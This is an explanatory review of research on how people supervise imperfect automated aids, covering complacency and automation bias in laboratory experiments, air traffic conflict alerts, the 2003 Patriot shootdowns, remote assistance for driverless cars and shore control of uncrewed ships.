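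If an engine overheats without triggering an alert and the operator has not checked the gauges for 20 minutes, the operator is showing complacency, which in Meyer's terms is too much reliance. If a program labels a bus as a missile launcher and the operator looks at the photograph but approves the label anyway, the operator is showing automation bias, a case of too much compliance. An operator who overlooks a fault because no alert sounded could be showing either complacency or automation bias.

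Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Operators became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

A missed failure does not prove that an operator was complacent. Under the cost rule for silences, an operator with a good enough aid should not check the gauges, and will sometimes miss a fault as a result. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, note that some theorists think it sensible to check an aid less when it has a good record. To call an operator complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much checking was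 right, and most experiments report only how many failures people caught.

### A steady record and a second task

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed low or high throughout for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

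After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people using one whose reliability changed. High reliability alone can't explain this, since some of the constant routines had low reliability. Constant reliability also seems to have made people less vigilant.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the routine's reliability varied. Operators of several vehicles always have other tasks, so a test in which participants only monitor may find no complacency with a system that would cause plenty of it in service.

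The engine-alarm experiment by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey suggests the same pattern among the failures that the alarms missed. Every group with an alarm detected 91% to 96% of all failures. If the students responded to every alert, those with the 69% alarm must have found about two-thirds or more of the failures it missed, while those with the 94% alarm must have found fewer than half.

### The first failure

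Operators often handle an aid's first error after a long run of good performance worse than they handle later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. Their own experience gives them little protection against it, because they may never have seen the aid fail. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 judgments, an operator who has seen 500 of them has a 61% chance of having seen no errors, the same record a perfect aid would produce.

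Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared the effects of wrong and missing advice when an aid first fails. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process. Except for a control group that never had an aid, they received correct diagnoses from an aid for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none.

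The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one, which slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate. Wickens and colleagues attribute the larger loss of accuracy to automation bias and the smaller one to complacency.

This doesn't mean that misses are the milder error for an operator of uncrewed vehicles. A participant who expects a diagnosis and gets none can see that something is wrong with the aid, but an engine alert that misses a failure is silent, just as it would be if the engine were healthy.

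In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) at the US Naval Research Laboratory had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes across the three feeds, one silent miss and one false alarm. Two-thirds of the participants caught the false alarm, but only 34% caught the miss.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, trust in the aid fell among people who noticed its errors and rose among those who did not. This pattern is unhelpful because operators who miss an error learn nothing from it and keep working with more confidence in the aid.

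The experiment had no group with a less reliable aid or no aid, so it can't show that the feeds' good record caused people to overlook the miss. Each person also encountered only one miss, which may have been unusually hard to see.

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap in detecting misses and false alarms in an earlier experiment with many more errors, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. They gave 96 people three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. People overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms, and caught fewer errors of either kind when the workload was high.

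A display's reliability made little difference to how well people caught its errors. Eye tracking showed that people also divided their looking about equally among the three displays, which Foroughi and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. If people set one level of checking for the whole group, the 70% display's errors would have led them to check the 95% display more closely than they otherwise would have. The result therefore doesn't rule out that reliability breeds inattention, because it leaves open how closely people would have watched three displays that were all 95% reliable.

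### Aids that do more of the job

A designer can also give the aid more of the work, so that it proposes or takes actions instead of only diagnosing. In *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) describes how automation helps while it works, but the more of the work it does, the more performance suffers when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect.

The main evidence comes from a pooled analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid had a higher degree if it took over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage. The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree and correlated the ranks with the results. A correlation of +1 means that the measured result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

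| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse recovery. The workload result was of borderline significance, and the individual experiments disagreed about it.

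The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing aids that only analyze information with aids that also choose an action. There the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both from the same group in Berlin, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Recovery is probably worse when the aid chooses because people who choose the actions themselves keep track of the situation and can take over more easily.

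RoboLeader and the Air Force Academy's route planner are on the riskier side of that line. If taking over quickly matters most, the pooled result favors an aid that reports which drone is low on fuel over one that reassigns the drones. With many vehicles, however, the operator may not have time to choose every action.

In the recovery experiments, the automation stopped working altogether and people resumed the task by hand. A planner that proposes a bad route, however, keeps working, so the operator first has to notice the error. The pooled analysis counted wrongly accepted advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, not as a failure to recover.

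Researchers dispute whether the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulation, measures and results were too limited to support that conclusion. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and still doubted that the trade-off applies to complex work. Only three of the 18 pooled experiments used experts. The trade-off looked no different in those three, but they are too few to establish whether it holds for trained drone crews.

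### Showing the operator the aid's reasoning

If operators miss errors because checking takes effort, a display that shows how the aid reached its advice might help. Researchers call this transparency. A group at the University of Western Australia has tested it in a series of experiments on managing uncrewed vehicles.

In their task, a program called the Recommender compares two vehicles for a mission on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Hazards along a vehicle's path, such as thunderstorms, change these values, and the weight of each factor varies by mission. The Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant accepts it or picks the other, Plan B. The fullest display adds bar graphs that show each vehicle's scores and how much each hazard changed them.

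Gegoff and colleagues gave 193 people 120 missions each, with a Recommender that was 65% or 90% reliable and a partial or full display of its reasoning. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each with a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed half of the missions with very little of the Recommender's reasoning displayed and half with all of it.

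| Measure, with less reasoning → with full reasoning | Gegoff and colleagues | Tatasciore and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 88% → 94% | 86% → 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 67% → 65% (90% aid) | 72% → 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 18.0 s → 13.5 s | 11.7 s → 10.7 s |

The acceptance and time figures for Gegoff and colleagues are averaged over both reliability levels. An acceptance counted only if the participant also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate.

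Seeing the aid's full reasoning helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. People with the full display rejected 76% of bad plans when the aid was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with the more reliable aid did not examine its reasoning closely, though they had no eye-tracking data to confirm this.

Other experiments with similar tasks also did not find that people got better at rejecting bad advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency led people to reject less of the bad advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested the display when people had to hurry, and it again made them more willing to agree with the aid.

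One reason may be that the display repeats the aid's mistakes. If the Recommender overlooked a thunderstorm, the only sign in the graphs was a missing symbol above one bar. To catch the error, the participant had to compare the bars with the map, a check the display was supposed to make unnecessary. The full display also outlined in green whichever vehicle the Recommender had wrongly scored as better.

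In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students took 14.2 seconds per correct decision with a display that showed no reasoning, 19.9 seconds with the partial display and 15.7 seconds with the full one. Good graphics can therefore remove most of the delay caused by reading the reasoning, but the students were still faster without it.

In half of the missions in the 2025 experiment, people saw the graphs without recommendations. They were slightly better at spotting inaccurate information in these missions (94% against 93%), which suggests that they examined the graphs more closely. But they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%). On these figures, the small gain in spotting inaccurate information would not justify withholding the recommendations.

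Overall accuracy can hide the problem with bad advice. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a pooled analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy and speed and also made people depend on the aid more. Both effects can occur if the aid is usually right, because most decisions then consist of accepting good advice. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the full display raised overall accuracy from about 82% to 86%, and almost all of the gain came when the advice was good. The students had scored about 83% while practicing without any aid.

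Labeling the aid's advice with its confidence did not solve the problem either. Tatasciore and colleagues marked each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident for half of their sample. The labels reflected the aid's actual reliability, with 90% of the "highly" confident recommendations correct and 60% of the "somewhat" confident ones. They made no difference to overall accuracy, because people became more suspicious of the less confident advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. People rejected 74% of the bad advice labeled "somewhat" confident and 64% of the bad advice labeled "highly" confident.

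High reliability does not always produce too much compliance. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students steering a simulated ship followed a collision-avoidance aid 71% of the time, although the aid was right 87% of the time. The students' only job was to avoid the other ship, and they made one decision at a time, which are the conditions in which complacency is least likely.

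Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied how much money depended on each choice of vehicle and let participants pay a small penalty to check the advice with a calculator. When the stakes were high, participants checked more and rejected more of the bad advice, but they reported a higher workload. Making the automation more transparent did not make their decisions more accurate, and it led them to use the calculator less.

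### Rare errors across many vehicles

An operator who supervises twelve vehicles can face frequent errors even if each vehicle's aid rarely fails. If each aid makes one judgment a minute and is right 99.9% of the time, it makes an error about every 17 hours, but the twelve together make one about every 83 minutes. If the operator catches a third of these errors, the rate at which people caught the miss in *Near-Perfect Automation*, one goes uncaught about every two hours.

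A more reliable aid can let fewer errors through even if the operator never checks it. With an aid that is 90% reliable and an operator who catches 80% of its errors, 20 errors in every 1,000 judgments get through. With an aid that is 99% reliable and an operator who never checks it, only 10 do. If all errors were equally harmful, the more reliable aid would do less harm.

Some errors do more harm than others, and average reliability doesn't show which ones remain. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, and a labeling program calls every ambulance a military truck. If it labels everything else correctly, it is 99.9% reliable but always wrong about ambulances. An operator who has seen hundreds of correct truck labels has little reason to open the photograph when the program mislabels an ambulance.

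The conditions that cause an aid to fail may also keep the operator busy. Bad weather can degrade the cameras on several drones at once and force new routes for all of them. An average error rate taken over mostly calm flights would include few of those errors. The operator would also be less likely than usual to catch them, since people in the experiment with three displays caught fewer errors under a high workload.

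The key measure is how often a busy operator supervising the full team of vehicles catches a particular dangerous error the first time it occurs. Estimating it takes many participants because each can experience a first failure only once. Even with 73 participants, 34% of whom caught the miss, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 45%.

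## Evidence from systems in service

Air traffic controllers, air defense crews and the staff who support driverless cars all work with imperfect aids, and their mistakes can kill people. Records of their work can show whether laboratory findings hold for trained operators with long experience. But organizations that rely on an aid rarely keep a comparable group working without it, and their records mostly cover errors that someone noticed.

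### The FAA's conflict probe

American controllers who handle cruising aircraft have two aids that predict when two aircraft will come too close. Conflict Alert uses each aircraft's current speed and heading to project its path two or three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and looks up to 20 minutes ahead. When Rein and colleagues studied the probe in 2012, its warnings appeared only on a second screen, which a controller working alone seldom looked at. The FAA was considering moving the warnings to the main radar display, but controllers generally thought the probe raised too many false alerts.

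FAA engineers had tested the probe on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centers. Controllers resolve most conflicts before they happen, so the engineers shifted the times of flights to create some. A conflict meant that two aircraft came within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The engineers also counted harmless pairs of aircraft that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other at Washington, or 30 miles and 5,000 feet at Chicago.

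Rein and colleagues calculated the measures below from the results. Washington's figures are the best that any of 30 trial versions achieved on each measure, and Chicago's all come from a single improved version.

| Measure | Washington | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, counting every correct silence | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Reliability, counting no correct silences | 19.2% | 24.4% |
| Conflicts the probe caught in time | 91.0% | 98.9% |
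| Alerts that were true | 19.8% | 24.5% |

The FAA's pooled analysis put the crossover point at 65%. The probe is far above that figure on the first count and far below it on the second. Neither comparison shows whether the probe would help, because the pooled studies differed in how they counted cases with no alert.

The Chicago figures imply that for every 100 conflicts and false alerts combined, the engineers' definition added about 1,350 correct silences. Counting only 116 of those would have been enough to reach 65%. Many of the others concerned aircraft so far apart that no controller would have worried about them.

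The share of alerts that are true avoids this problem because it does not count periods without an alert. At Washington, the improvements cut false alerts from about nine per true alert to about four. A controller would notice that change, but the pooled studies did not give a crossover point for this measure.

In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight certified controllers work realistic traffic with the probe. The researchers meant to vary its reliability, but a set-up error kept the settings the same in every session, so the experiment couldn't locate a threshold. The controllers ignored the probe when its alerts appeared only on the second screen. When the alerts appeared on the radar display, they used it, although it was less reliable than the version in service, and took less than half as long to correct a poor altitude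 instruction.

That is the closest evidence here to a comparison with unaided work, and it favors an aid whose alerts are mostly false. However, observers noted that some controllers reacted to the probe instead of searching for conflicts themselves. The participants belonged to a group that reviews the FAA's software, so they knew the probe better than most controllers would.

One controller thought the probe had missed a conflict between two aircraft that were due to pass about six miles apart. The probe was correct under the five-mile rule and had shown a lesser warning on the second screen. Controllers in the study wanted warnings for such near-conflicts but disagreed about what distance should trigger them, suggesting values from 5.5 to 8 miles. Engineers and operators can therefore disagree about when the same aid has made an error.

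### Controllers and false conflict alerts

A cry-wolf effect among controllers would be dangerous because a late response to a true conflict alert leaves little time to turn an aircraft. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in 494 live alerts from five American control centers. The alerts came from the busiest two-hour periods on two or three days at each center.

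Using radar tracks, the researchers projected each aircraft's original course forward to judge whether the alert was true, and inferred that the controller had responded if either aircraft changed course. About 47% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% at one center to 58% at another.

| Outcome | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aircraft changed course | 1.5% | 18% |
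| The aircraft came closer than the rules allow | 21% | 3% |
| Controller began to act before the alert, among alerts with a response | 58% | 37% |

Controllers almost always acted on true alerts. Centers with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts but not more losses of separation. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009) found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centers responded later. Leaving an aircraft alone after a false alert is usually correct, so this pattern is not a cry-wolf effect.

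The result fits the laboratory work better than it first appears. Between 42% and 72% of the alerts at each center were true, whereas the slowest responses in the experiments came when only a quarter or fewer were. Controllers could also see the raw data on the radar screen, and the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared in the chemical plant experiments when people could check the alerts. Wickens and colleagues add that most of the false alerts were close calls, which may have reassured controllers that the system was working.

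The third row of the table depends on an estimate. An instruction takes roughly 20 to 25 seconds to show up as a change of course on radar, so the researchers assumed that if a change appeared sooner than that after an alert, the controller had acted before the alert. If that is right, the alert often confirmed what the controller already knew, and response times are a poor measure of how much controllers depended on the aid.

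Controllers seem to have needed the alerts most when the paths of two aircraft made a conflict hard to picture. Wickens and colleagues report in the journal version that controllers relied on the system more in those cases but complied with it less. This is worrying because they were leaving the monitoring to the system and then responding less readily to its alerts.

Other counts of false alerts are much higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centers were a nuisance. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller ignored could look like a nuisance, and the estimate can't be used to test for a cry-wolf effect. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers'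 situation awareness*, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from West African airspace over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. That rate is far outside the range in the American study that had a reassuring result, so that result may not apply there.

In 2006 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote to the FAA about 11 accidents. In several of them, according to AIN (2006), an aviation news outlet, air traffic control software gave a timely warning but the controller did not pass it on to the pilot. In one of these, a Learjet hit a mountain in 2004, killing all five people on board. AVweb's *ATC Warnings Inadequate, NTSB Says* reports that an alarm sounded twice and a visual alert stayed on the screen before two Cessnas collided over El Cajon, California, killing three people. The controllers told investigators that they had neither seen nor heard an alert.

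Nobody has documented that earlier false alerts caused these failures. Failing to notice an alarm is different from hearing it and not believing it, although years of false alarms might contribute to both. The accidents also can't be used to estimate how often controllers handled similar alerts well. In the radar study, about one true alert in 67 received no response, but the few hours of traffic it covered included no accidents. These findings are compatible, because even a low rate of non-response across a whole country's traffic could occasionally lead to a disaster.

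### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defense system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles.

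A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that a Patriot battery had classified a returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defense.

The inquiry also found that the system's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

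A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system ran largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With a base rate like that, even a very good classifier produces many false alarms. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. At one in 1,000 there would be 41 false alarms, and more than four-fifths of the alerts would be false. The odds that an alert was real were probably worse than this, because one sortie could pass several batteries.

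The misclassifications, the training and the time limit in the shootdowns are documented. Accounts often blame the operators for trusting the machine too much, but that trust is an inference. Under the cost rule for alerts, an operator who can't check an alert and expects to die if they ignore a true one has reason to obey it even when they doubt it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little raw data and a minute to use it, so they might have fired even if they had doubted the system.

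The published inquiries also don't report how often Patriot crews saw a friendly aircraft labeled as a missile and held their fire. Without that figure, two shootdowns aren't enough to tell whether crews caught most of the system's errors or hardly any.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the largest current example of a few people supporting many vehicles. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request to a remote worker, who sees the camera images and suggests what to do. The request works like an alert, but unlike in the drone experiments, the worker also advises the software, which can reject the advice.

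In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they run this work. The table summarizes the replies, including letters from the driverless truck company Aurora (2026) and the robotaxi companies Waymo, Tesla and Zoox.

| Company | Staff and vehicles | How often vehicles request help | Crashes or near misses involving remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 workers on duty, over 3,000 vehicles | Withheld, but falling per mile | Withheld |
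| Tesla | No numbers | No answer | No answer |
| Zoox | No numbers | No answer | Refers to public crash reports |
| Motional | No numbers | No answer | None |
| Aurora | No numbers | "Varies" | Describes none |
| May Mobility | "Relatively small number" of workers | Withheld | Withheld |
| Nuro | No numbers | No answer | No at-fault incidents in 1.7 million miles |

Waymo published the same staffing figures in *Advice, not control* (2026). They come to about 43 vehicles per worker, far more than in any drone experiment. According to Waymo's letter, nobody watches a particular car or group of cars. A request goes to any free worker with the right training, the exchange typically lasts seconds, and the worker returns to the pool. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the workers as overseeing the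 3,000 cars.

The ratio is therefore a poor guide to workload. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour a worker is on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds and the 70 workers on duty spend half their time on requests, they could answer 4,200 an hour, or about one for every six miles driven. If requests were 100 times rarer, the same staff would be idle almost all the time. The request rate is needed to tell which case is closer to the truth. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose it.

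An average rate would still hide the busiest moments. Waymo said its cars sent a spike of requests when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, and that the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. This is an example of the shared fault described earlier, in which many vehicles need help at once for the same reason. Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote workers are and can add staff or take robotaxis out of service when necessary.

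Waymo also reports that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before a worker replies. These requests resemble false alarms to the worker, because the reply makes no difference. It is unknown whether this makes workers careless. Answering requests is their only task, so they can't ignore one as easily as a pilot can ignore an alert. In laboratory studies, people with a single task were the least complacent.

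At least one vehicle has acted on wrong advice, although every company says that its vehicles would reject unsafe advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The office suggests that a slow connection or a worker without a US driver's license might have contributed, but it offers no evidence for either. How often cars act on wrong answers from remote workers is unknown, because neither the number of wrong answers nor the number that cars rejected is public.

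The larger gap in the evidence concerns misses. A drone operator who doubts an aid that has raised no alert can check the gauges, but Waymo's workers do not monitor cars that haven't requested help, so the system relies completely on the software to detect its own difficulties. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations that its software can't handle, requests help in 950 and gets the right answer every time. The company's log of remote sessions would contain no errors. The company would learn of the other 50 only if they led to a crash or a complaint, or if someone reviewed recordings of ordinary driving.

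Crash statistics can catch some of those cases. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. That is strong evidence about the service as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the remote workers contribute, because there is no comparison with the same cars running without remote help.

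### One operator for six ships

Remote supervision of ships is at an earlier stage. The European research project MUNIN, which ended in 2015, designed an uncrewed cargo ship and a shore control center where one operator would watch six vessels. Researchers examined this proposal in simulators, so it doesn't show that one person can safely supervise six ships at sea.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes two ways to supervise a ship that sails itself. In one, the operator evaluates incoming information and decides whether to take over. In the other, the operator stays on standby until the system requests help. The first resembles the drone experiments, and misses would leave the operator with less attention for all six ships. The second resembles Waymo's arrangement, and a miss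 would go unnoticed unless something else revealed it.

Operators usually have more time to supervise ships than drones or cars. If checking one ship takes two minutes, a round of six takes 12 minutes, during which a ship sailing at 12 knots covers 2.4 nautical miles. Two ships heading straight at each other at that speed would get 4.8 nautical miles closer. That may be acceptable in the open ocean, but not in a crowded strait, so the number of ships one operator can safely supervise depends on where they are.

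Taking over a ship is harder than monitoring it. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and concluded that operators' unsafe actions cluster around handovers and emergencies. An operator who steps in after hours of quiet first has to work out what the ship is doing and what is around it, and meanwhile nobody is checking the other five ships. The review draws largely on hazard analyses, simulators and prototypes, so its findings are predictions of where operators will fail rather than records of failures in service.
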